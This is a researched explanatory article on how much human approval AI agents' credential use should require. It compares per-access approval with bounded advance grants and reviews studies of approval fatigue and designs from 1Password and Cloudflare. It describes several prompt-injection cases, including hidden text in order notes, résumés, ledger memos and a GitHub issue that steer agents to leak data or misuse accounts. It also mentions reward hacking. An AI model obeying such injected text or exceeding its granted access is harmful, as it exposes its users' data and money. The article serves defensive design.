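# Choosing between per-access approval and delegated autonomy for an AI agent's credentials

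## Agents, credentials and the tiers of oversight

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and then does it by calling other software. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, which plans; a memory of earlier steps; tools, which are functions for jobs such as querying a database or sending an email; and the environment on which the tools act. Ordinary software mostly follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand, whereas an agent chooses its steps while it runs, based partly on what it reads. Nobody can therefore list in advance every request it will make.

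Most systems that an agent could usefully act on require a credential, a password, key or token that the system accepts as evidence that the bearer may enter or act. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, treats an agent as one more client application whose identity and permissions the server has to establish. Whoever deploys the agent has to decide how it gets its credentials and whether a person must agree before it uses them.

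In a hypothetical example, a shop runs an agent that handles refunds overnight. It starts at 02:00 and must finish by 06:00. It makes 40 reads of the production orders database, issues up to 20 refunds of at most $200 each through a payments service, and posts one message to the staff channel. (Production means the live systems and data that customers or the business depend on, as opposed to test copies.) The agent needs a separate credential for each of the three systems and must present it for every operation, so each night involves at most 61 credential uses and $4,000 in refunds.

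### Long-lived keys and short-lived tokens

The quick way to set this up is to copy an API key, a string that a service accepts in place of a login, from the payments service's settings page into the agent's configuration. The NIST blog post *Back to the Future* acknowledges that this is often the fastest way to get an agent working, but it has long-known drawbacks. The key does not identify the caller, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it. It typically gives access to the whole service, and copies tend to be left unprotected in configuration files and logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that the service cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised one, and that revocation (ending a credential's validity before it would expire) is manual and irregular for such keys. If the refunds agent holds the shop's general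 payments key, the key itself does not impose the $200, 20-refund or 06:00 limits.

An authorization server issues a short-lived token for a stated use, and the token expires automatically after minutes or hours. Under OAuth, the common standard for giving one program limited access to another, a token can include an intended recipient and a scope, which lists what the bearer may do. With just-in-time issue, the server creates the token only when a particular step needs it.

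An agent still has to obtain its first token, and using a permanent secret to do so would leave the same problem in place. Surapani and colleagues separate proof of what the program is from permission to act, and grant permission only after checking the user, the policy and the request. *Agent identity architectures* (Li, 2026), a post from the password-manager company 1Password, describes how this works on a cloud platform. The platform gives each run a fresh identity token, and the job exchanges it for credentials that cover only what the current stage requires, so there is no lasting secret in storage to steal.

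A thief can still use a stolen token until it expires, unless the service also requires proof that the caller holds a matching key. Scopes are also coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `email.send` doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task. Similarly, a token with the scope "refunds" might permit a refund to anybody.

### One access, from request to log

During the night, the model reads an order and produces a structured request to refund the customer $84, specifying the refund function, the order number and the amount. At this point the refund is only a proposal. In the usual arrangement, which South describes, an enforcement point, such as a gateway that every call must pass through, intercepts the request, and a separate decision point applies the rules and returns "permit" or "deny". *Delegated authority, running locally* (Culea, 2026), another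 1Password post, lists what the check must establish: which agent is calling, for whom, whether it may do this right now, and whether anyone can prove afterwards that it happened. If the rules require a person's approval, the request waits for it before going any further.

After a "permit", a credential broker attaches the token to the outgoing request. A broker is software that holds credentials and supplies or uses them for the agent, so the agent doesn't need to see them. The payments service verifies the token and pays, and only the result goes back to the agent. Culea keeps tokens away from the model because a model may repeat anything in its context. An outsider can make it do so through prompt injection, which is text placed in what an agent reads that makes it follow the outsider's instructions.

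*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) presents a working broker that checks the token on every call, regardless of what the model has concluded, and appends the chain of delegation to a log designed to reveal tampering. Such a log can serve as an audit trail, showing which agent did what, for whom and with whose permission. Many current logs don't contain enough information to do this. South notes that services often record an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it, and recommends tokens with separate fields for the person who gave the authority and the agent that used it.

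Culea's own design, for an agent on a developer's laptop, gives the agent an identity document valid for ten minutes or less and an access token valid for about 15 minutes. Each call also needs a further token, which lasts about 60 seconds and works only for the declared purpose and tool. Culea describes an attack on an agent that has permission to open a pull request, a proposed change to shared code. Something the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to delete a branch and push to production. The call fails because no token exists for those operations. The design is a reference architecture, and Culea says that nobody, including 1Password, has shipped all of it.

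### Access is not action

Permission to use a credential is separate from permission for each thing the agent does with it. 1Password has an integration that lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sign in to websites. A prompt shows the person what Claude has requested, the person picks the logins to release, and 1Password's software fills them into the page without showing them to Claude. 1Password says this protection covers the storage, approval and delivery of the login, "not the agent's behavior once a session exists". If someone approves a login to a shop's admin site, whether the agent then reads one order or cancels a thousand depends on what the account can do and on the agent's own safeguards.

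The refunds agent presents a credential for each of its 61 operations. If its builder had let it log in once to each system and keep the connection open, three approvals would have covered all 61, and the approver would not have seen any individual refund. Even a separate approval for every refund leaves a gap in oversight if the approval prompt omits the order and the amount, or if nothing afterwards limits the token to that order and amount.

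For this reason, Surapani and colleagues place the authorization decision at the moment of the tool call. In their view, a valid token is not enough; the system must also check whether this operation, on this target and with these arguments, falls within what the person delegated. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, partly meets this requirement by including transaction details in the token request. South makes a similar distinction for data, where an agent may have permission to read a customer database while a separate control masks personal details before they reach the model.

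### The tiers of oversight

An oversight tier sets when a person must give approval before an agent may use a credential. The NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) mentions only the two ends of the range, approval by a person and autonomous action, but there are several workable arrangements between them.

Under per-access approval, a person agrees each time the agent asks to use a credential. 1Password's *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* describes one such process. The agent reports that it needs a login, and 1Password finds the right one, asks the user, and enters it into the browser only if the user agrees. The refunds agent would make up to 61 such requests a night. Coding agents commonly ask for approval of commands in the same way. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing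 LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found approval at run time in 15 of them, mostly as a prompt for each command or call. Those prompts concern actions more than credentials, but the same person has to answer them, and too many requests lead to approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing without reading.

Under session approval, a person agrees once, and the agent may use named credentials until the task ends or time runs out. One "yes" at 02:00 would cover the refunds agent until 06:00. 1Password's integration with Claude falls between per-access and session approval. It raises a prompt for each new request, but an approved login stays available until the agent's session ends, for at most nine hours. Wang and colleagues also describe "always allow" buttons that let a user fix an answer for the session or permanently.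 A permanent "yes" has no end date, so it is effectively no longer session approval.

In risk-based approval, fixed rules or a model sort the agent's requests, and a person reviews only those judged risky. In South's version, the decision point lets routine actions through and sends an anomalous one to the person's own device for explicit approval. A rule for the refunds agent might allow all 40 reads and the message, but require approval for refunds above $150. Wang and colleagues cite Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as an approximation that relies on a boundary instead of a risk score. Codex runs commands without asking inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine, and prompts the person when it needs to go outside it.

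A bounded grant moves the human decision to before the run. It is authority given in advance for named resources, operations, amounts and a period, and the agent uses it without further questions. For the refunds agent it would allow read-only access to orders, up to 20 refunds of at most $200 and one message, all between 02:00 and 06:00. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) makes the case that institutions already delegate like this, by approving rules instead of every act, and gives the idea a formal shape as a "delegation envelope". Leaving out the time index, the envelope is the set

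D = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

where A is the set of actions open to the agent and ∧ means "and". An action a belongs to D only if it passes all four tests: σ for its meaning, ε for the evidence behind it, π for procedure and ι for the institution's rules. A $180 refund on an order with no recorded complaint could satisfy the shop's limits and still fail on evidence. Inside the envelope the agent acts, at the boundary it must ask, and outside it must escalate or abstain. A bounded grant in the strict sense drops the asking. The 21st refund simply fails, because a check outside the model refuses it.

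How much such a grant limits an agent depends on what the grant covers. 1Password's *Supercharge your workflow* recommends a dedicated vault for the task's credentials, a token that can read only that vault, and a log of each retrieval. This setup limits which secrets the agent can fetch, but if one of them is the general payments key, the agent can still do anything that key allows.

An open-ended grant gives an agent authority in advance without such limits, typically through a long-lived administrator key. Few people would defend this as a policy, but it becomes the default when someone uses such a key to get an agent working and then leaves it in place. Li writes that most pipeline agents run on long-lived credentials that nobody has ever rotated (replaced on a schedule), scoped or revoked. Li gives no count, and 1Password sells the alternative. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a single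 author's proposal for hardware-held agent keys, similarly says that agents today get "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets", also without a measurement. Wang and colleagues offer something closer to evidence on where lax defaults lead. They trace every public incident in their collection to tools that allow all actions until the user restricts them, though this is a pattern among known cases and doesn't provide an incident rate.

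Delegated autonomy covers both bounded and open-ended grants, since under either the agent uses credentials without asking a person at the time. An open-ended grant puts far more at risk. For the refunds agent, the bounded grant caps the night's refunds at $4,000, while the open-ended grant exposes whatever the payments key can reach.

### 1Password's three authority models

Some of these terms already have another meaning in the industry. Li classifies agents by whom they act for. An agent with delegated authority acts for a named human, inherits that person's permissions within a set scope, and must leave a record that traces back to that person. Coding assistants and browser helpers are typical examples. An agent with bounded authority acts for a system or workflow, with no human in the chain. Li's examples include scheduled billing jobs, and the refunds agent also fits this category.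 An agent with autonomous authority pursues a goal over a long period with little or no oversight. It may start other agents, and it may turn out to need systems that nobody anticipated, for example when repairing live infrastructure.

"Delegated" in this scheme means that a named human stands behind the agent, which is different from delegated autonomy. For example, 1Password's integration with Claude is delegated in Li's sense, but a person must approve every release of a login. "Bounded" is nearly as misleading. Li reports that organisations routinely give agents with bounded authority far wider permissions than any single run requires, so an agent can have both bounded authority and an open-ended grant.

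### Four questions for choosing a tier

The choice of tier for a given credential turns on four questions.

1. How large is the blast radius, the most damage that someone could do in production with the credential before anyone stops it?
2. Will the agent make an unattended run, one during which no person is available to answer it?
3. Is there live visibility, so that someone, or an automatic control, sees an access soon enough to stop its effects?
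4. What do the laws and standards that apply to the deployment require?

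## The case for approving every access, and how well approvers do

The case for per-access approval begins with accountability. If the shop's finance manager must agree before the refunds agent uses the payments credential, a named person is responsible for each use. When a refund is wrong, the shop knows whom to ask. If the agent had instead acted under a rule written six months earlier, the shop would have no such person to ask, because the rule's author never saw the refund.

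Approval also comes before the access, so it can stop an agent that has taken instructions from an outsider. Suppose a customer hides text in an order note telling the agent to sign in to the supplier's account and change the bank details there. If the model follows the instruction, the finance manager sees a request for a supplier login. She has no reason to expect one from a refunds job, so she refuses. *Agent Authenticator* describes a real attack from 2025 in which the agent needed no new credential, because one token covered everything its user could reach. Someone posted a malicious issue, a public note normally used to report bugs, on the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent that read it went on to read private repositories and publish their contents.

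Per-access approval also reduces risk between tasks. An agent that has to ask each time keeps no credential of its own, so a thief who copies its configuration finds no credential to steal, and nobody has to remember to revoke access when the job ends. 1Password promises "no standing approvals" in its integration with Claude.

US officials disagree about whether agencies can provide this much human attention. At a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026, reported by MeriTalk (2026), Ajay Phogat, senior advisor to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said that the human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, citing cutbacks and limited contract support. He still would not give an agent his own privileges, because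 he considers today's models too immature. He wants agents to work with minimal access, under continuous monitoring, and then report back. Both officials were discussing oversight in general, and Phogat did not claim that a person should approve each use of a password. But Rojas's objection applies most strongly to per-access approval, where the staff time required depends on how many requests arrive and how long each takes to judge.

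### 1Password for Claude, step by step

The user sets up 1Password for Claude only once. 1Password uses the Mac's code-signing checks to confirm that the requesting program is Anthropic's Claude app, and the user confirms the pairing. After that, each agent session gets its own cryptographic keys, and no session can access a login released to another.

When Claude reaches a login page, it asks 1Password for a login instead of asking the user to type one. It describes what it is trying to do, such as signing in to example.com, and may attach a short reason. 1Password uses this description to look for matching items but otherwise treats it as untrusted. 1Password displays the text as plain text so a request can't imitate its own screens.

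A prompt in the 1Password desktop app then shows which item Claude has requested from the user's vault, 1Password's encrypted store. The user can approve the item, choose a different login or deny the request. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, the user confirms the choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint. The app sends the approved login over an encrypted channel to the 1Password browser extension. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in and submits the login form, then checks that the submission went through. If it failed, the extension clears the page before Claude resumes reading. Claude receives only the item's title, username and website, and whether the attempt succeeded. The extension fills in a login only on a page that matches its saved website, so a look-alike site gets no login even if the user approves the request by mistake.

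The extension also has a feature called Agentic Mode, which hides the extension's own interface in any browser tab that an agent controls. This is not another approval step, but it stops the agent from clicking on one of 1Password's ordinary autofill suggestions and obtaining a login that nobody had approved. Agentic Mode is on by default, works even for people who have not set up 1Password for Claude, and ends when the agent's session ends or the tab closes.

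The extension keeps approved logins encrypted in memory, never on disk, and discards them when Claude signals that the task is complete or the browser closes. The nine-hour limit applies if neither happens, perhaps because the agent crashed. The website's own session may stay open after the login is discarded, until somebody signs out or the site ends it, so "nothing stays open between tasks" may be true of the stored login but not yet of the account.

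The integration is in beta, runs only on Macs and supports only logins and one-time codes. The refunds agent could use it if the agent worked through the payments service's website while the finance manager sat at her computer, but not to obtain the API tokens the agent uses now. 1Password also lists a compromised Claude app among the risks it accepts. Such an app could send false requests, though 1Password says each one would still need approval in a prompt naming the app. The protection then depends on whether the person reads the prompt and refuses.

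### Approval signed with a passkey

An approval prompt gives no protection if the agent can answer it. An agent that controls a computer can click buttons, and so can malware running under the same user account. *Agent Authenticator* therefore has the approver sign with a passkey, a pair of cryptographic keys that belongs to one website or service. The private key stays on the approver's device, usually in secure hardware, and the device signs only after a gesture such as a touch on a fingerprint sensor. The agent can't read the key or make the gesture, so it can't produce the signature.

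The approver first signs a mandate that lists the services and actions open to the agent, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. A separate program, the authenticator, holds the agent's keys where the model can't reach them. Suppose the mandate requires approval for refunds and the agent asks to refund $84. The authenticator sends a summary to the finance manager's phone. If she approves, her passkey signs a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the request's details, including the action, the payments service's address, a counter and a one-time challenge from the service. If anyone changes $84 to $840, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. Nobody can reuse the signature, because the service accepts each challenge only once and requires the counter to rise every time.

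The paper applies the design to the Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 and 2026, which stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to insert itself into software packages the victims maintained. Its author expects that the design would have blocked the worm, because every publication would have needed a person's approval. The author bases this judgement on incident reports and has not built the full design. The signature shows that a particular person agreed to a particular action, but not that she read the summary. The paper leaves approval fatigue to future user studies.

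### Consent fatigue and what an approval rate can prove

In its post *Back to the Future*, NIST calls the same problem consent fatigue and considers it a severe risk of relying too heavily on human approval. It compares agents' requests with a known attack on logins that users confirm by phone. An attacker who already has the password triggers repeated confirmation requests until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. NIST expects people to develop the same reflex with agents that ask too often, because clicking "allow" keeps the work moving. The habit is probably harder to break with agents, because most of their requests are legitimate and should be approved, whereas the victim of a login attack knows she isn't trying to log in and has reason to suspect every request. NIST offers no measurements, but its argument challenges the accountability claim, because if people approve without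 thinking, their approvals no longer show that anyone meaningfully authorised the action.

The most widely quoted approval rates come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

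An approval rate can't show this on its own. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, b the rate at which a user approves harmless requests and h the rate at which she approves harmful ones. Her overall approval rate is

A = (1 − p)b + ph

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that an approver grants 97% of the harmless ones, refusing the rest because they are clumsy or unnecessary. Her overall approval rate is 96.9% if she refuses every harmful request and 97.0% if she approves them all, so it reveals almost nothing about how well she catches harmful requests. To measure that, a researcher has to plant requests known to be harmful and count how many she refuses. The researcher also has to count refusals of harmless requests, since a person who rejects everything would otherwise look vigilant. If the share of harmful requests she catches fell during a session, that would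 suggest fatigue.

Other behaviour fits Anthropic's reading better than the 97% approval rate does. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't agree to whatever appears on the screen, though many of the rejected plans may have been unwanted rather than dangerous. Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

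*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. In one case, the agent asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often approval works.

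Developers' own accounts are similar. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64% said they did so often. The figure was lowest, at 21%, for reading secrets or other sensitive files, the action closest to releasing a credential. People who checked the agent's code carefully were almost as likely as the rest to approve actions without close review (61% against 67%, a difference well within chance). Those who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to do so (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample isn't representative of developers. Even so, it gives little reason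 to expect that expertise or awareness of risk will make people careful approvers.

### How often people catch a harmful request

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands, which approval rates don't measure. It hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

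That decline is the most direct evidence of fatigue so far, but the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result while making the alternative, a model that reviews commands in the user's place, the default for most of its subscribers. Its evidence from real use is weaker, because it comes from sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and a model did the grading. Among the manually approved sessions in that group, 6.3% contained an action with production-level harm that the user had not explicitly requested, but this figure does not show how common such actions are in ordinary use.

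People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Each of the 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions by an assistant. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. A group of 34 participants had to approve or deny every action, with a plain description of what it would do. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions.

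They still approved 96 of 238 overreaching requests, or 40.3%. Some of these may have been welcome. Nearly 90% of the group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would appreciate. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. About a third of the group let the assistant read private messages, and a third let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

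Yan's study contains the best evidence in favour of asking every time. One group approved each action, while a second set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. After adjustment, the second group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). But the rules themselves let little overreach through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions when asked. The comparison shows that a rule to ask later is weak protection, but it provides little evidence about firm limits. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, which makes the groups less comparable.

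In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each to approve or reject, half of them malicious. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval screen. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 55.0% of the malicious requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones.

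| Study | Who decided | Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One planted in each session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The lowest catch rate comes from the study in which harmful requests were rarest. This is consistent with people ceasing to look after seeing only harmless requests for a while, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare. But the three studies also differ in their participants, tasks and wording, and nobody has yet varied only the share of harmful requests. Real deployments are likely to resemble the first row in having few harmful requests, since attacks on a shop's refunds agent would be rare on most nights.

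Two other experiments suggest that approvers won't notice their own lapses, although neither tested approval prompts. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, such as choosing a job candidate when a hidden note in a résumé had misled the agent. Only 8.6% perceived the deception and 2.7% identified it correctly, while 75.3% had felt confident that they could perceive risks from AI. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study, 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't reveal. They fixed 28 of 71 defects. On the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. Time averaged 10.8 minutes for the defects they caught and 5.8 for those they missed, which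 made it a better guide than confidence.

Suppose an injected instruction makes the refunds agent attempt five false refunds of $200 each in one night. If the refunds are within the agent's limits and no one checks them, the shop loses $1,000. If the finance manager refuses false requests at the rate in Yan's study, she lets about two through and the expected loss is $404. If she refuses only 5%, the rate Anthropic measured after 50 prompts, the expected loss is $950. The order of the night's work would matter too. If the agent did its 40 reads before it paid anyone, the last ten refunds would reach her after at least 50 earlier prompts. She might do better than Anthropic's testers, because the money is her employer's and a refund is easier to understand than a shell command. The shop could measure her catch rate by planting a few false requests and counting how many she refuses.

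### Asking less, showing more and approving one operation

Defenders of human approval can reply that bad prompts explain these results, and that better ones would make people better approvers. One remedy is to ask less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that fatigue and lack of time affect how closely people monitor agents. It recommends making important actions easier to review without constant interruption. Wang and colleagues describe systems in which a person approves a plan once instead of every step, and the 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people do engage with them. But in walkthroughs of five commercial agents, Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they could barely inspect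 or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission policy, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any in advance.

If the shop exempted the 40 reads and the staff message, the finance manager would have 20 requests a night instead of 61. That would keep her clear of the steepest part of the decline Anthropic measured. It would not by itself make her careful, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. In Yan's study, people with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, and they approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40.3% for people who answered every prompt. Their own rules determined which requests reached them, so the comparison doesn't prove that fewer prompts made them more lenient, but it gives a reason to doubt that a shorter queue is enough.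 Exempting the reads also gives up part of the original position, because nobody would then be accountable for each use of the orders credential.

Better information has stronger support. Wang and colleagues observe that a prompt such as "Allow this action?" with no context leaves people essentially guessing, and that most prompts in production show only a raw command on one line. The four screens that Hossain and colleagues compared gave progressively more help:

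- A short description of the action led people to approve 55.0% of malicious requests.
- Adding the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient, brought this down to 43.3%.
- Adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps brought it down to 32.5%.
- Arranging the same facts into a statement of what the action would bring about brought it down to 24.2%.

The last screen addresses a problem that is hard to see in a single request. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so an approver who sees only the request to send it has no reason to refuse. The improved screen quotes the user's restriction and shows that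 the attachment contains the raw rows.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging those facts cut unsafe approvals by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each of the two richest screens. Approval of harmless requests fell from 91.7% with the plainest screen to 85.8% with the richest.

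Reading the extra information also takes time. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the consequences spelled out, compared with 16.3 seconds with the short description. For the refunds agent's 61 requests, that is roughly 34 minutes a night instead of 17. One manager could handle that for one agent, if she is awake, but an agency with hundreds of agents would face the staffing problem that Rojas described. Limiting the richer screen to the 20 refunds would reduce the time spent on it to about 11 minutes.

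Defenders can also narrow what each approval permits. The passkey design already does this by tying each signature to one exact action. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend showing the operation as a trusted recorder captured it, not as the agent describes it, and checking again if the details change after review. A deployer could also make each approval lapse if it isn't used within a short time, such as two minutes, so that a thief or a confused agent couldn't use it later. *Agent Authenticator* puts an expiry date on the mandate, and this would extend the idea to each approval.

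These measures secure the steps between the decision and the action, but they don't improve the decision. If the finance manager approves a false refund of $200, the system will carry out exactly that refund, once, within two minutes. Narrow approvals also mean more requests, which brings back the fatigue that the first remedy was supposed to relieve. The evidence therefore best supports a small number of requests, each about one consequential operation and each with its context on the screen. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and says its automated reviewer does not replace careful human review there. It has not published a catch rate for reviewers who work that carefully.

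## The case for a bounded grant made in advance

With a bounded grant, a person sets the limits on an agent's access before its first run, and nobody answers requests after that.

Defenders argue that a bounded grant puts human judgement where it does most good. The refunds agent can use credentials 22,265 times a year. If the finance manager reviewed only the refunds, on the richest of the approval screens that Hossain and colleagues tested, she would spend about 67 hours a year on as many as 7,300 decisions, nearly all of them about harmless requests. She could instead spend a full working week setting the limits and still save time. That would let her look up how large refunds usually are, find out what the payments service can enforce, and ask a colleague to check the result. She would then be accountable for the limits rather than for each refund.

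A limit also holds when an attacker has deceived the model. The model weighs an instruction such as "never refund more than $200" against other text, including text in an order note. A gateway that compares the requested amount with 200 is unaffected by the note because it never reads it. Surapani and colleagues accept that training can make a model less likely to propose unauthorised actions, but training doesn't rule them out or leave a record that anyone applied a policy. They also cite research on reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training measure while defeating its designers' purpose, as a reason to put the boundary outside the trained model.

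### The Agent Access Model

Cloudflare published a detailed design for bounded grants in August 2026. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock tries to reduce what an agent can do, so that there is less to judge at each access. Both main advocates of this approach have a commercial interest in it. Cloudflare sells network and computing services that could host the design's controls, and 1Password, which published Li's similar case for short-lived credentials, sells Unified Access, a product for managing what agents can reach.

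The design starts with a task template, which lists the operations, resources and recipients that one kind of task needs. Someone approves the template once and every run uses it, so the number of policies grows only with the number of kinds of task. For the refunds agent, the template would contain the limits already given.

When the scheduler starts a run, a component called the access engine works out the capability ceiling, the most that this run may do. In symbols,

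C₀ = T ∩ P ∩ S ∩ R

where T is what the template allows, P is the authority of the person or system that started the task, S is the authority of the agent service, and R is what the resource owners and the organisation's own policy allow. The sign ∩ means that an operation must belong to all four sets. If the task runs on the finance manager's authority and she may approve refunds only up to $150, a template that allows $200 still gives a ceiling of $150. A careless template can't give the agent more than she has.

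An identity broker then issues a token that names the agent, the person it acts for and the task. The token expires by the time the task ends. The broker ties it to a cryptographic key in the harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. Someone who steals only the token can't use it elsewhere without the key, which the model never receives.

Each time the model requests an action, the harness writes out the complete request, including the amount and the recipient, and freezes it. The access engine checks the frozen request against the ceiling, and the harness executes exactly that request or refuses it. A second check runs on the network, because an agent that can open its own internet connection can bypass the checks on tool calls. The network check can usually identify a connection's destination and block it if it is unapproved, but it usually can't read the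 contents, so it may not be able to tell a refund of $84 from one of $840.

The ceiling can also fall during the run, through what Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. The policy lists protected events, such as reading customer records, and the capabilities that each event removes for the rest of the task. The successive sets can only shrink:

C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ …

When the agent requests protected data, the harness withholds the response until every enforcement point confirms the agent's reduced set of capabilities, even if one never answers. Nobody, including the person who approved the template, can restore a lost capability during the task. Work that needs the capability must start as a newly authorised task, where restrictions on protected data still apply unless an authorised step lowers the data's classification.

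In this design, people still create and change templates, and they may also have to approve a high-risk action that the ceiling already permits. So the shop could still require approval for refunds above $150.

### Cloudflare's nightly reconciliation agent

Silverlock's main example is a finance team's nightly agent. It fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares the report with two production ledgers and posts a short summary to the team's channel. It can also open a support case with the processor when certain exceptions arise. The run goes as follows:

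1. The scheduler starts the task, and the access engine sets a ceiling that lasts ten minutes. The ceiling covers the processor's report, reads of the two ledgers, the support operation and one message in a fixed format. The broker exchanges the service's broad identity for a token limited to those operations.
2. The report arrives. The policy classes it as protected, so the harness holds it before the model sees it and removes access to the processor and its support desk. Only the two ledger reads and the finance message remain. Once every enforcement point has confirmed this, the harness releases the report and the agent reads the ledgers.
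3. A memo in one ledger contains hidden text telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries. The original ceiling allowed support cases but the reduced one doesn't, so the harness refuses, and a direct connection to the same destination fails at the network.
4. A trusted program checks the agent's result against a format that has room for a status and some totals but no free text. The program stores the result and posts it to the channel, so the agent can't put the account history in the summary either.

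The attack fails even though it manipulates the model. A human approver would have had to notice that a support case, normal on other nights, was wrong on this one. But the example illustrates a design, and Silverlock reports no test. Data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised, an output format that allows too much, or a route that bypasses the checks.

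The refunds agent would be harder to protect this way. It has to pay money after reading customer data, so the ratchet can't remove the payment operation. The shop would have to narrow the operation instead, for example by allowing refunds only to the card that paid for the order and only up to the order's price. It could also reduce the staff message to a count and a total.

Silverlock limits the model to tasks that run under a single authority. Suppose a shared assistant serves Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not. If it answers Bob from a summary it made for Alice, it leaks the figures, but if it uses only what both may see, it becomes less useful to Alice. Silverlock identifies no widely deployed system that solves this end to end.

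### Token exchange, proof of possession and rich authorization requests

The token in Cloudflare's design relies on two existing OAuth standards. The first, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), defines how a program trades one token for another. The program sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the party it acts for, and can add an actor token, which identifies the party doing the acting. It can also specify where it will use the new token and the scope it wants. The server may return a narrower token with a shorter life. In the standard's first example, the new token lasts one minute. For the refunds agent, the token could identify the finance manager as its subject and, in a field called `act`, the agent as the party acting for her.

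The server decides whether to include both names. If the agent sends only a subject token, the new token identifies the finance manager alone, and the payments service can't distinguish the agent's refunds from hers. The exchange doesn't normally cancel the original, broader token, so the shop gains little if the agent can still access it. Revoking the original token later doesn't necessarily revoke the new one. A request for several scopes at several services covers every scope at every service, so the shop would do better to request separate tokens for orders and payments.

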